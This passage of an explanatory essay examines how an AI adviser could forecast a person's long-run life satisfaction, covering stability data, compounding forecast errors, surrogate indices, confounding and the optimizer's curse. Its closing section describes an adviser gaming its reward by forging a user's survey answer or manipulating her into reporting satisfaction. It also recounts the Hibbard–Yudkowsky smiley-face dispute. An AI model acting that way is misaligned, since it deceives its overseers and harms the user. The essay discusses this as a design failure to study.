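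Other methods give higher figures. In *Most People's Life Satisfaction Matches Their Personality Traits*, Mõttus, Realo and colleagues (2024) combined people's own ratings with ratings by others who knew them well to remove random error and each rater's biases. They estimated a correlation of 0.70 over about ten years. The illustration gives nearly the same figure, 0.67, once the temporary part is removed. *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* reports 0.66 among 4,999 people who answered five satisfaction questions each time. Averaging five answers cancels some noise, so the higher figure doesn't mean that these people's lives were steadier than those in the German panel. In *Life satisfaction and domain satisfaction*, Buhler, Scheling and colleagues (2026) also found high stability across 98 samples totaling 252,647 people.

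Even when life satisfaction is stable on average, some people's changes a lot. When Fujita and Diener compared each person's average over the first five years with their average over the last five, the correlation was 0.51. About 24% of people had changed by more than chance would explain, and almost 9% had changed by three points or more. An adviser that forecast no change would be roughly right about most of these people but badly wrong about the rest. Such large errors may be more likely for people facing a big decision.

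### Repeating a one-year forecast

A developer can make a direct twenty-year forecast by training a model on pairs of ratings taken twenty years apart. An iterated forecast instead uses a model trained to predict one year ahead, feeding each prediction back into the model until it reaches the twentieth year. This model can learn from every pair of consecutive interviews, including last year's, but any mistake in the yearly step enters the calculation twenty times.

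Suppose a new job raises someone's satisfaction by 2 points, and 90% of the remaining gain lasts through each year. If the model has learned a rate of 95% instead, its forecast after one year is only 0.1 points too high, which would be easy to overlook in a test.

| Years after the event | True gain | Predicted gain | Error in the level | True total so far | Predicted total so far | Total overstated by |
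|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 6% |
| 5 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 0.37 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 15.2 | 30% |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 15.8 | 24.4 | 54% |
| 40 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 17.7 | 33.1 | 87% |

The totals are in point-years, where one point-year is a gain of one point that lasts for a year. The error in the level peaks after about thirteen years and then shrinks, because the true and predicted gains both fade towards zero. The error in the total keeps growing, because each year adds another overestimate.

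A test of year-forty ratings would therefore make this model look fairly good, even though it estimates the job's lifetime value at nearly twice the true figure. Hibbard wanted machines to value long-term satisfaction, which in practice means adding up many years, so the total is the figure that matters. If each year is given 0.9 times the weight of the year before, the overstatement over twenty years falls from 54% to 34%, but only because the later years count for less.

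A developer could easily make this mistake. In the table that compares two versions of the trait-state model, the version without a stable part needs an *a* of 0.95 instead of 0.90 because it treats people's usual level as a very slow change. The Replication Index post is a real example. It analyzed three waves of German data and left out the stable part, since estimating one takes at least four waves. It estimated a yearly stability of 0.95 for life satisfaction, while studies that separate out the stable part find about 0.9. A model built the same way would predict ordinary ratings well but expect the effect of a new job to last far too long.

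Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) explains that if scores contained no noise and changed step by step, the correlation between the first and third interviews would equal the product of the correlations between consecutive interviews. Noise makes it larger than the product. If the correlations are 0.64 between the first and second interviews, 0.32 between the second and third, and 0.256 between the first and third, the reliable share of each score is 0.64 × 0.32 / 0.256, or 0.8. But a stable part of the scores also makes the first-to-third correlation larger than the product, so three interviews aren't enough to separate the stable part from noise.

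Direct forecasts avoid repeating the yearly mistake. A model can estimate how much of a gain remains after ten years from the ratings of people who took a similar job ten years earlier. If there are 100 such people and their ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the typical sampling error of their average is 0.2 points, well below the iterated model's error of 0.5. With only ten people, the sampling error is about 0.6 points, so the iterated forecast may be better. Direct forecasts therefore suit common events such as marriage, but there may be too few precedents for a nurse's move to a particular city.

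Iterated forecasts can also miss risks if they carry forward only the average. Suppose the nurse would leave her profession if her satisfaction ever fell below 4. Her average path stays near 6, so the model never simulates her leaving, even though a few bad years could easily push her below 4. Simulating thousands of possible paths, with random good and bad events in each, would include that risk. Direct forecasts include it automatically if enough people in the records went through something similar.

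Developers should at least test a model at the horizon they intend to use. In the phone and wristband data analysed by Nicolaou and colleagues, a general forecasting model called TimesFM predicted the next night's sleep with a typical error of 10 minutes, compared with 26 for another model, PatchTST. Eight days ahead, TimesFM had an error of 42 minutes and PatchTST one of 34. These results cover sleep over days rather than wellbeing over years, but they show that the ranking of two models can change with the horizon.

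### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, a theorem in reinforcement learning, applies to a machine that learns from a simulator like Hibbard's. It limits the difference between the total reward a plan earns on average in the simulation and the total it earns on average in reality.

The lemma requires a limit, *ε*, on the simulator's error over one step. In every situation and for every action, the simulator's probability for any outcome must be within *ε* of the true probability. If *ε* is 0.01 and the nurse has a 10% chance of finding a partner this year, the simulator's estimate must be between 9% and 11%.

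After one year, the simulated and real futures have diverged with a probability of at most *ε*. After two years the probability is at most 2*ε*, and after *k* years at most *kε*. Once they have diverged, the yearly rewards can differ by the whole length of the scale, *M*. Adding up *H* years gives

error in the expected total ≤ *ε* × *M* × *H*(*H* + 1) / 2

On a scale from 0 to 10 with an *ε* of 0.01, the limit is 5.5 point-years over ten years and 21 over twenty, so doubling the horizon almost quadruples the limit. If the plan has no end date but each year counts *γ* times as much as the year before, the limit is *εM*/(1 − *γ*)². This is 10 point-years when *γ* is 0.9 and 40 when *γ* is 0.95, so a machine that gives more weight to the distant future needs a much more accurate simulator.

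This limit is a worst case because it assumes that every divergence turns the best possible life into the worst and lasts until the end. Real mistakes are usually smaller, partly cancel out, and fade as people adapt. Suppose the simulation has a 1% chance of going wrong each year, always by being too optimistic, but each mistake starts at 2 points and fades by 10% a year. The expected error over twenty years is then about 2.4 point-years, compared with the limit of 21.

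Real errors can exceed the limit if the lemma's assumptions fail, and those assumptions are strong. The simulator's description of the present must contain everything that affects the future. A survey record of the nurse's age, job and income doesn't, since it leaves out how she gets on with her sister. The rules by which one year leads to the next must stay the same, or the simulator must know how they will change. The plan and the way rewards are scored must also be the same in the simulation and in reality.

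The hardest requirement to meet is that *ε* applies to every situation the plan could lead to. A test on held-out records measures average accuracy in situations that were common in the past. If an AI's plan leads people into rare situations, the one-year error there could be much larger than the test showed.

Even a perfect simulator can't predict which future will happen. The lemma limits the error in average totals, and that limit is zero if every probability is right. But the nurse may be the one person in ten who meets a partner this year, so her life can differ greatly from even a flawless forecast of the average.

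### Events, societies and people that change

Surveys record how often people lose a spouse or a job, so a model can estimate these risks without knowing when such an event will happen. It has no similar basis for estimating the risk of events that nobody in its data has lived through. Mõttus and colleagues found that personality predicts life satisfaction very well in normal circumstances, but noted that the link could weaken in a war zone, where most people might be unhappy whatever their personality. A model trained on peacetime data would keep forecasting high satisfaction for cheerful, organised people after a war began.

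Retest correlations can't detect a change that affects everybody equally. If every person in a country became one point less satisfied, their order would stay the same and so would the correlation, but every forecast of "no change" would be a point too high. For this reason, Bleidorn, Hopwood and colleagues treat the stability of people's order, changes in the average, and differences in how individuals change as three separate questions in *Longitudinal Experience-Wide Association Studies (LEWAS)*. A correlation alone would not show, for example, that satisfaction clearly fell over the period for 18% of people in Fujita and Diener's data and clearly rose for only 6%.

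Direct twenty-year forecasts are particularly vulnerable to changes in society and technology because they rely on records that began at least twenty years ago. An iterated model can learn its yearly step from recent data, but repeating that step assumes that the next twenty years will all resemble the last few.

People's personalities also change over time. Bleidorn and colleagues report that most young adults become more emotionally stable, conscientious and agreeable, and that individuals differ most in how they change during those years. Anusic and Schimmack likewise found that differences between people become more stable with age, so long-range forecasts may be less accurate for a 25-year-old than for a 55-year-old. Some of this apparent increase in stability may arise because panel members also get more practice at answering as they age.

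Hibbard compared the unpredictability of minds with that of the weather. In a weather forecast, a tiny error in today's measurements can grow until the forecast is useless. In the trait-state model, by contrast, an error about someone's present circumstances matters less each year, and forecasts get worse because new events keep happening. A single life can still be as sensitive to small changes as the weather, for instance when a missed train leads to a marriage. But people come to marry in many different ways, and satisfaction often drifts back afterwards, so a forecaster may predict the rating fairly accurately while getting the events of the person's life completely wrong.

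### Forecasting again and stating the uncertainty

If the adviser asks the nurse for a new rating every year and starts again from her answer, its errors have less time to build up. In the new-job example, a model given the true remaining gain each year would never be more than 0.1 points wrong about the following year. Real ratings are noisy, so the adviser should combine each new answer with its earlier forecast instead of relying on the answer alone.

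Regular updates also expose a faulty model. A first-year error of 0.1 points is hard to detect. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a developer needs data on about 1,600 people for the error to be twice as large as chance would typically produce. After five years the error has grown to 0.37 points, and about 120 people are enough. A developer who compares old forecasts with what happened could therefore find the flaw years before the twenty-year results come in.

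But updating a forecast can't undo a decision already made. If the nurse sells her flat and moves, and the adviser lowers its forecast three years later, she may no longer be able to afford to return. Updating works best for choices that people can make in small steps or reverse easily, such as renting in the new city for six months. For choices such as having a child or emigrating, the long-range forecast has to be good enough when the person decides.

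An adviser can make long forecasts less misleading by giving a range. The illustrative figures and a bell curve give an 80% interval for the nurse's rating of 4.4 to 8.2 after one year and 4.3 to 8.8 after ten. A forecast based only on the national average would give 4.4 to 9.6. Even the one-year interval includes both a poor life and a very good one, which a single figure such as 6.5 would hide.

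A well-calibrated 80% interval contains the later rating about 80% of the time. The developer has to check this separately for each horizon, because a model can be well calibrated at one year and overconfident at ten. Iterated models are prone to overconfidence at long horizons if they feed forward a single best guess and don't add new random events at each step. Past data can't fully test whether an interval allows for unprecedented changes. A developer can widen the interval to allow for them, but has to judge by how much.

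### Predicting long-run effects from early results

Waiting twenty years for the results of an experiment is rarely practical. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed a shortcut called the surrogate index, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines as a prediction of the long-run outcome from short-run measures and background facts. Technology companies use such methods to decide whether to keep product changes.

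To apply the idea to the nurse's decision, researchers would first use an old panel to train a model that predicts people's satisfaction after ten years from their satisfaction, health and friendships after one year, along with facts such as age. They would then run a new experiment in which some nurses chosen by lottery get help moving to another city. A year later, they would measure the same things in both groups and use the model to predict each nurse's satisfaction in year ten. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated long-run effect of the help.

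*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind this method. The experiment must compare similar groups, which a lottery ensures. The relationship between early measures and later satisfaction must be the same in the old panel and the new experiment, so social change is as much of a problem here as for any direct forecast. The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that once researchers know the early measures and background facts, knowing who received the help must not improve their predictions of later satisfaction. The move must therefore affect the nurse's life in year ten only through things the researchers measured in year one.

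Companies have tested the method against results they later observed. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared its estimates with actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the estimated effects were indistinguishable from the real ones. Choosing whom to target based on revenue from the first one to six months, without an index, did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

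*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 200 experiments at Netflix with 1,098 test groups. It predicted effects at day 63 from an outcome's own values over the first 14 days, and reached the same statistical conclusion as the real day-63 data about 95% of the time. That figure could make the method look better than it is if most of the changes had no clear effect, because a rule that always predicted "no clear effect" would also score well. The paper reports two figures, 79% and 65%, for the share of changes with a clear benefit at day 63 that the method identified.

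This is encouraging evidence for revenue and viewing over months. Life satisfaction over decades is much harder to forecast, and the German data on life events show one way surrogacy fails. Separation and disability lower satisfaction by similar amounts in the first year, but on average people recover fully from separation and only partly from disability. An index based only on first-year satisfaction would give both groups the same forecast. To distinguish them, it would have to include the event itself, or at least early measures such as pain and mobility.

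*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a different failure, in which something unmeasured influences both the early and the late outcomes. An index built from the early measures then tends to exaggerate long-run effects. Adding more early measures makes it more plausible that they capture the whole effect, but this problem may remain. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, a change improves the early outcomes but worsens the later ones.

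A person's usual level of satisfaction is this kind of hidden influence. With the illustrative figures, someone who is one point above average in year one will be about 0.49 points above average in year ten and 0.40 in year twenty, mostly because people who are satisfied now have usually been satisfied all along. If a programme lifts the changing part of somebody's satisfaction by one point in year one, only 0.39 points remain in year ten and 0.14 in year twenty. An index trained on the panel would predict 0.49 and 0.40, overstating the ten-year effect by a quarter and making the twenty-year effect almost three times too large.

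Including several ratings from before the experiment would let the model separate a person's usual level from a recent gain. Noise would then cause the opposite error, because the model would learn that a rating above someone's usual level is often just a good day and predict that only about 0.21 points of the gain remain in year ten. Averaging several ratings from the first year would reduce this error, and so would repeating the experiment and following some participants for the full ten years.

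## Choosing actions from uncertain forecasts

To compare moving with staying, the adviser has to know how moving would affect the nurse, not just how satisfied other people were after they moved. The two can differ greatly, as the example of marriage shows.

### Why married people are happier

A hypothetical town has 100 cheerful people, who rate their lives at 8 when single, and 100 gloomy people, who rate theirs at 6. Marrying raises anyone's rating by 0.3 points. If 80 of the cheerful people marry but only 40 of the gloomy ones do, married people average 7.6 and single people 6.5. A model given only marital status will correctly predict this gap of 1.1 points, but advice that treated the gap as the benefit of marrying would overstate that benefit almost fourfold.

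Statisticians call this confounding. Something else, here temperament, affects both the choice and the outcome, so the gap has two parts:

observed gap = effect of marriage on those who married + gap that would have existed anyway

In the town, the two parts are 0.3 and 0.8 points. To measure the second part directly, a researcher would have to know how the married people would have felt if they had stayed single. In *Does Marriage Make People Happy, Or Do Happy People Get Married?*, Stutzer and Frey (2004) say the best available comparison would be people who wanted to marry but stayed single through bad luck, provided the bad luck itself didn't make them unhappy.

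In the German panel, singles who were at least four years away from marrying were already 0.31 points more satisfied at age 20 or 21 than singles who never married, after adjustment for income, education and other factors. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of 0.16, but it is about as large as the 0.30-point gap between married people and singles in the whole sample. Around age 30 the two groups were equally satisfied, and after that the future spouses were again happier.

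Comparing each person's ratings over time, as in the studies of life events, removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as a cheerful temperament. Chen and van Ours (2018) did this in *Subjective Well-being and Partnership Dynamics*, using five years of data from the Dutch LISS panel. People with a partner rated their happiness at 7.71 on average, and people without one at 7.12. Comparing different people who were similar in income, health and other characteristics gave a gap of 0.60 points for men and 0.45 for women. Comparing each person's ratings over time reduced the gap to 0.26 for men and 0.27 for women. About half of the original gap therefore came from happier people being more likely to have a partner.

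This method still can't remove influences that change at the same time as the partnership, such as a new job that makes someone both happier and more sociable. Rising happiness might also help people find partners, so Chen and van Ours checked whether singles who had become happier were more likely to have a partner one to four years later. They found no such effect. Their estimates also depend on only 614 transitions between being single, cohabiting and married, among 6,702 people.

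The choice of comparison years also matters, because happiness peaks around the wedding. When Stutzer and Frey left out the three years on either side of the wedding, the same-person estimate was still 0.31 points. Odermatt and Stutzer, using the same panel and a different baseline, found almost no gain left after five years. Both analyses compare people with themselves, so comparing people this way isn't enough to settle how much marriage helps in the long run.

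Giving a model more facts usually improves its predictions but can worsen its estimates of effects. *Mind the "Happiness" Gap*, a study of four countries, found that the apparent benefit of marriage over cohabitation for disadvantaged British women disappeared once the analysis accounted for how satisfied they were with their relationship. If marriage makes people happier by improving their relationships, holding relationship satisfaction constant removes that benefit from the estimate. A developer who gave a model every available fact would make this mistake without noticing, because the model's test scores would go up.

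### What trials add

Randomisation removes confounding because cheerful and gloomy people are equally likely to be assigned to each option. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2021) applied it to decisions that researchers could never impose. People who were undecided about questions such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship tossed a virtual coin on a website. For important decisions, people whose toss came up in favour of a change were more likely to make one, and six months later they were happier than those whose toss came up against it.

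Many people ignore such a coin, but a researcher can still estimate how the change affected happiness. Suppose 60% of those told to change do so, compared with 40% of the others, and those told to change are 0.2 points happier on average. The coin altered the decisions of only 20% of people, so the change must have raised their happiness by an average of 0.2 / 0.2, or one point. This assumes that the toss affects happiness only through the decision, which may not hold for people who follow the coin and then want to justify having done so.

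The result also applies only to people who were so undecided that a coin could sway them, so it is good evidence about a nurse who has hesitated for months but not about one who knows she wants to stay. Natural experiments have similar limits. The plant closures and migration ballots described earlier show what happened to particular workers and applicants, and an adviser has to judge how closely the nurse resembles them.

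### Language models that match answers but misjudge effects

Trials are expensive, so some researchers ask language models to simulate the participants. They usually judge the simulations by how closely the simulated answers match real ones. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether a close match also means accurate estimates of an intervention's effect.

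Li and Ji used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of eleven short interventions about climate change, or none. One intervention told people how many scientists agree about the causes of climate change. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, scored by the number of trees planted in a task. Li and Ji gave three small language models each participant's profile and the text of any intervention that person had received, then asked the models to predict the person's answers. They compared the results with two kinds of regression.

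| Average error, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Effects of interventions | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models' errors on individual answers were 1.07 times as large as the regressions', but their errors on effects were 2.10 times as large. Some of the error in both cases is noise in the experiment, because dividing the participants by country and intervention leaves about 80 people in each group. The noise was the same for both methods, so it doesn't explain why the language models did worse.

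Li and Ji picked prompts using only people who had received no intervention, as a developer without trial data would have to do. The prompt that best matched people's answers showed each model the real answers of six similar people, but it increased the error in the estimated effects of interventions in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which made the models reason from a person's values to their behaviour, reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations. It didn't consistently improve the match with people's answers, so a developer could easily have rejected it.

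This is partly because the models tied action too closely to belief. The correlation between the two was 0.11 among the real participants and 0.39 in GPT-4o mini's simulated answers. A model that overstates this link will predict that a persuasive text changes behaviour when it may only change opinions. An adviser could make a similar mistake by assuming that a nurse who says she values adventure will enjoy an adventurous move.

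Li and Ji found a similarly weak relationship in two more climate experiments with 20,785 participants. These results may not apply to life satisfaction, and all three models are much weaker than current ones. Powdthavee asked a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, a question closer to the nurse's decision by changing only the income in a person's profile. Each step up the ten-step scale raised predicted satisfaction by 0.154 points, compared with a difference of 0.262 points between different people one step apart. We would expect the first figure to be smaller, since richer people differ in other ways too. But nobody raised these people's incomes and measured the effect, so we can't tell whether 0.154 is right.

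### The optimizer's curse

Even an adviser with an unbiased forecast for every action will tend to be too optimistic about the one it picks. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse. Value estimates always contain errors, and choosing the highest estimate favours options whose errors happen to be positive (Smith and Winkler, 2006, *The Optimizer's Curse*).

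Suppose ten possible jobs would all leave the nurse at exactly 6.4, and the adviser's forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each forecast is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the ten will be about 7.17 on average, so the adviser will overrate the job with that forecast by about 0.77 points on average. The more jobs the adviser considers, the larger this error becomes.

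| Equally good actions compared | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 |

The curse weakens when some actions really are better than others, because the best one can then get the highest forecast without a lucky error. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three evenly spaced options. With forecast errors of 0.5 points, their results imply that the chosen option is overrated by 0.42 points if the options are equal, 0.27 if neighbouring options differ by half a point, and about 0.1 if they differ by a whole point. The original paper put the middle figure at only 0.11 because of a mistake in the simulation. The curse is strongest when options differ little compared with the errors in forecasting them, which is probably often true of a person's realistic options.

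If the ten jobs are equally good, the nurse loses nothing whichever one she takes, although she may be disappointed. She can lose a lot if the adviser compares the job with the highest forecast to her present life, which it can assess much more accurately. Suppose her happiness is 6.4 now and would be 6.2 in each of 100 jobs elsewhere. The highest forecast among those jobs will be about 7.45, so the adviser will recommend a move that makes her worse off.

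The problem is worse when some forecasts are less accurate than others. If 100 jobs are equally good, but forecasts have errors of 0.2 points for the 50 familiar jobs and 0.8 points for the 50 unusual ones, the highest forecast for a familiar job will be about 0.45 points too high and the highest for an unusual job about 1.8 points too high. The adviser will nearly always recommend an unusual job, only because its forecasts for those jobs are less accurate.

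### Shrinking the forecasts

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start from a prior, an estimate of how good such actions usually are, and move each forecast towards it. If actions of this kind average *m* with a standard deviation of *τ*, and forecast errors have a standard deviation of *σ*, the corrected forecast is

*m* + (forecast − *m*) × *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

When the actions don't differ, *τ* is 0 and every forecast shrinks to *m*, which is correct for the ten identical jobs. When *τ* and *σ* are both 0.5, each forecast moves halfway to *m*. The job with the highest forecast out of 100 will then have an original forecast about 1.77 points above average and a corrected one about 0.89 above. If the prior and the errors are as assumed, that job really is about 0.89 points better than average, so choosing the winner no longer makes the forecast too high.

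Shrinking can change which action is chosen when some forecasts are more uncertain than others. If all are equally uncertain, it lowers the highest forecast but leaves the choice the same. Suppose *m* is 6.4 and *τ* is 0.5. A familiar job with a forecast of 7.0 and an error of 0.25 shrinks to 6.9. An unusual job with a forecast of 7.6 and an error of 1.0 shrinks to 6.6, so the familiar job is chosen.

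A developer has to estimate *m*, *τ* and *σ* from data, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the correction loses its guarantee if the prior is wrong. One alternative is to choose the winner with one part of the data and estimate its value with another. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compared several methods and found that this kind of splitting works best when the options are similar, while methods that repeatedly resample the data often do well when the differences are moderate.

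All these corrections can fail when a wide search reaches situations unlike the training data. The error of 0.5 comes from tests on ordinary lives. Suppose the search finds a plan that combines a new city, a new profession and a new circle of friends, with a forecast of 9.0. Correcting for the ordinary error shrinks the forecast to 7.7, which still looks excellent. If the true error for such plans is 2 points, the forecast should shrink to about 6.5. The adviser has no records of similar plans from which to estimate this larger error.

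Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how large the resulting mistakes can be. They simulated assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work, but designed the simulation so that no assignment could do better than chance. They then applied a published method that learns from past placements, chooses new ones and uses a model to estimate the improvement. The estimated gain in employment was around 60%. Studies of real refugees that used this type of evaluation had reported gains of 22% to 75%, but the evaluation can't show whether those gains are real. One of the research teams has since begun testing its method without relying on a model, and its preliminary results look promising.

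The usual safeguards don't prevent this. Bastani and colleagues prove that false gains can be arbitrarily large even if the model is accurate and well calibrated, past decisions were random, and one half of the data is used to choose a plan and the other half to evaluate it. One reason is that flexible models are designed to pull their estimates towards simple patterns to avoid memorising noise. If only a few people in the records moved somewhere isolated, a model may shrink its estimate of the harm of isolation almost to nothing. This hardly affects its average accuracy, because isolation was rare. But the model will greatly overrate a plan that sends many people to isolated places for better pay, and a second model trained on the other half of the data will make the same error.

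A safer test uses recorded outcomes instead of the model's guesses about what would have happened. If past decisions were random, an evaluator can look only at people who received the action that the new system would have chosen, and give them extra weight to represent everyone else. With two equally likely actions this uses half of the records, but with 100 it uses about 1%, so the results become very noisy. Most records of people's lives also don't come from random decisions. That may be why model-based evaluation is so common. Bastani and colleagues found it in 53 of 55 relevant papers from ten years of *Management Science*, and 35 of those used the same model to choose decisions and to evaluate them.

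### Forecasts that change what they predict

Acting on a forecast changes the outcomes that the next model learns from. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such forecasts performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their example, a bank predicts that a customer may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces economists' study of the problem back to work on economic forecasting from 1928.

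Developers usually respond by retraining the model on new data. For example, an adviser might recommend a pleasant town to thousands of nurses. If the model forecasts a satisfaction of 6, few nurses move there, and those who do end up at 7. Each extra point in the forecast attracts enough people to raise rents, which lowers the newcomers' satisfaction by half a point. A model trained on the early movers forecasts 7, so more people arrive, and they end up at 6.5. The retrained model forecasts 6.5, fewer people come, and satisfaction is 6.75. With further retraining, the forecasts settle at about 6.7, where they match the newcomers' actual satisfaction.

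If each extra point in the forecast lowered satisfaction by 1.5 points instead, the forecasts would swing more widely each time, from 7 to 5.5, 7.75 and 4.4. A forecast of 6.4 would still come true, but retraining would never reach it. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges if a small change in the model changes people's outcomes by a small enough amount, and if the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), a single stable model may not exist, or may be extremely hard to compute, when forecasts strongly influence outcomes.

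Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if it is the best one for the data that its use produces. A stable model may still be bad for people. If an employer passes over nurses forecast to be unhappy in senior posts, and they become unhappy because their careers have stalled, the forecasts come true and retraining does not change the model.

A stable model does not always have the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. In one version, a forecast of 75% is stable because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% raises the real chance to 77%. This forecast is further from the real chance, but its average squared error is lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A system trained to minimise its errors could therefore lower them by making people's lives more predictable,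 even before anyone rewards it for making people happier.

Acting on forecasts can also remove the evidence needed to correct them. If the adviser tells every nurse with an ailing mother to stay, and they all do, later records will include none who moved. The adviser could then be wrong for decades about how happy these nurses would be if they moved, even if its forecasts for staying remained accurate.

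### Acting more cautiously

One cautious rule is to compare pessimistic estimates instead of best guesses. If moving has a forecast of 6.9 with an error of 1.0, and staying has a forecast of 6.4 with an error of 0.3, subtracting one error from each gives 5.9 and 6.1, so the adviser recommends staying. Researchers who train agents on fixed records use a similar principle, called pessimistic learning, to discourage actions that the records rarely contain. The rule doesn't change the choice if every action is equally uncertain, and it offers little protection if the model underestimates its error on unfamiliar plans.

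Pessimism also makes people miss good opportunities. If the forecasts are unbiased, the nurse gives up half a point on average by staying. The rule favours whatever people already do, especially for those with few similar people in the data, such as immigrants or people with rare illnesses. Levitt's results suggest that this loss could be large. NBER's *To Change, or Not to Change?*, a summary of his study, concludes that people facing a change may already be "too cautious for their own good".

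Comparing fewer options reduces the chance that a lucky error decides the choice. Comparing 10 equally good jobs instead of 100 cuts the overrating from 1.25 points to 0.77. A developer can also restrict the adviser to plans close to what people have done before, where its accuracy in tests is a useful guide. But when jobs differ in quality, a narrow search misses some of the best ones. With *τ* and *σ* both at 0.5, the highest-rated of 100 jobs is truly 0.89 points above average, compared with 0.54 for the highest-rated of 10. Whoever draws up the shorter list may also leave out the job that would have suited the nurse best.

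Small, reversible steps provide new evidence. If the nurse spends three months in the new city before selling her flat, her ratings there are not subject to the optimizer's curse, because the adviser didn't use them to choose the city. One answer is still too noisy to be much use. With the earlier illustrative figures for life satisfaction, variation from passing moods and mistakes alone has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Averaging twenty answers would reduce this to about 0.25 if these influences were independent, but they won't be if she gives all twenty answers in one bad week.

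Trial periods aren't possible for every choice, they take time and money, and their early results can mislead. She may be lonely for the first three months in a city she would later love, or excited by one she would later tire of. Where many people face the same choice, an adviser could randomise its recommendation in cases that look evenly balanced and learn from the results. Some people would receive the worse recommendation for the sake of later users, so the adviser would need informed consent from everyone in the experiment.

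Leaving the choice to the nurse lets her use what she knows about her mother, her sister and herself. It also keeps one mistake from affecting everybody. An AI that overrates a certain kind of move will do so for everyone it chooses for, whereas people choosing for themselves make partly different errors. But people also misjudge their own futures, often because they don't expect to adapt, and some will put off a change that would have helped them.

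The optimizer's curse still applies when the user makes the final choice, because the adviser selects the options she sees. If it searches 1,000 jobs and shows her the top three, all three forecasts will probably be too high, and she can't tell by how much. The adviser should therefore shrink the forecasts before showing them, tell her how many jobs it searched, and include staying in her current job as an option.

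## When an AI changes the signal or the person

An AI can raise predicted happiness without improving anyone's life, even if all its forecasts are accurate. Suppose a company rewards the nurse's AI adviser for the life satisfaction she reports next year. The adviser could falsify the survey by entering a 10 itself. It could also spend months persuading her to expect so little from life that she honestly answers 10. The record would then be true, but her job, health and friendships would be no better than before.

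These problems need different remedies. Better measurement can expose an answer the AI has forged, but it doesn't help when the AI has changed the person, because that person's answer is honest. Hibbard spent years disputing a version of the first problem, and in 2012 he accepted that the second was an error in his design.

### The smiley-face dispute

In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, circulated a draft book chapter on the risks of AI. It quoted Hibbard's 2001 plan to build a learned recogniser of happiness permanently into a machine's values. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling human. If it did, a superintelligent version might fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces", which are much easier to produce than happy people.

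In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that this scenario contradicts itself because it requires a machine that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a drawing from a face. He added that even simple neural networks can learn the difference.

Yudkowsky answered in an email to Hibbard that June. He argued that a machine has only the goal its training produced, even if people call it stupid for missing the goal they had in mind. The machine is the code itself, so there is no separate machine to check the code for mistakes. The problem is worse because a weak machine can't make molecular faces, so its trainers never get a chance to mark them as wrong. Once it can make them, the frowns of a few trainers count for very little against a vast number of tiny smiles.

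Later that month, Hibbard replied that people rely on shared categories all the time, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify things as they do. Nearly everyone agrees that a tiny smiley face is not a human. He also withdrew the idea of making the machine's recognition permanently unchangeable, and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper.

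### Which concept the examples teach

Yudkowsky developed his argument in the 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, which distinguishes telling two things apart from sorting them into categories. Any computer can tell two images apart by comparing their pixels. To sort a new image as happy or unhappy, it needs a rule, and many rules fit the same training examples.

An image of four pixels, each black or white, can look 16 different ways, and there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible rules for sorting those 16 images into "happy" and "unhappy". If trainers label eight of the images, 256 rules still fit every label but differ on the other eight. The essay considers images of 256 by 256 pixels. The number of possible images at that size has almost 20,000 digits, so trainers can label only a tiny fraction of them.

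A learning program chooses among these rules by its inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. The essay illustrates the danger with a story that Yudkowsky says may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks, using 50 photos with tanks and 50 without. It then sorted another 100 photos perfectly, but in the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Hibbard's machine could likewise pass every test on photos of people and still count a molecular smiley face as a smile, because no such face appeared in the photos.

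New technology also creates cases that older examples can't settle. Photos of living and dead people from ancient Greece wouldn't teach a machine whether switching off a brain-damaged patient's life support is murder, because nobody in ancient Greece had to decide that. This seriously limits Hibbard's appeal to agreement. He was right that people agree about molecular smiley faces and that a machine could learn this, but people have not agreed on whether a simulated person can be happy, or whether someone is better off after an AI has redesigned their brain.

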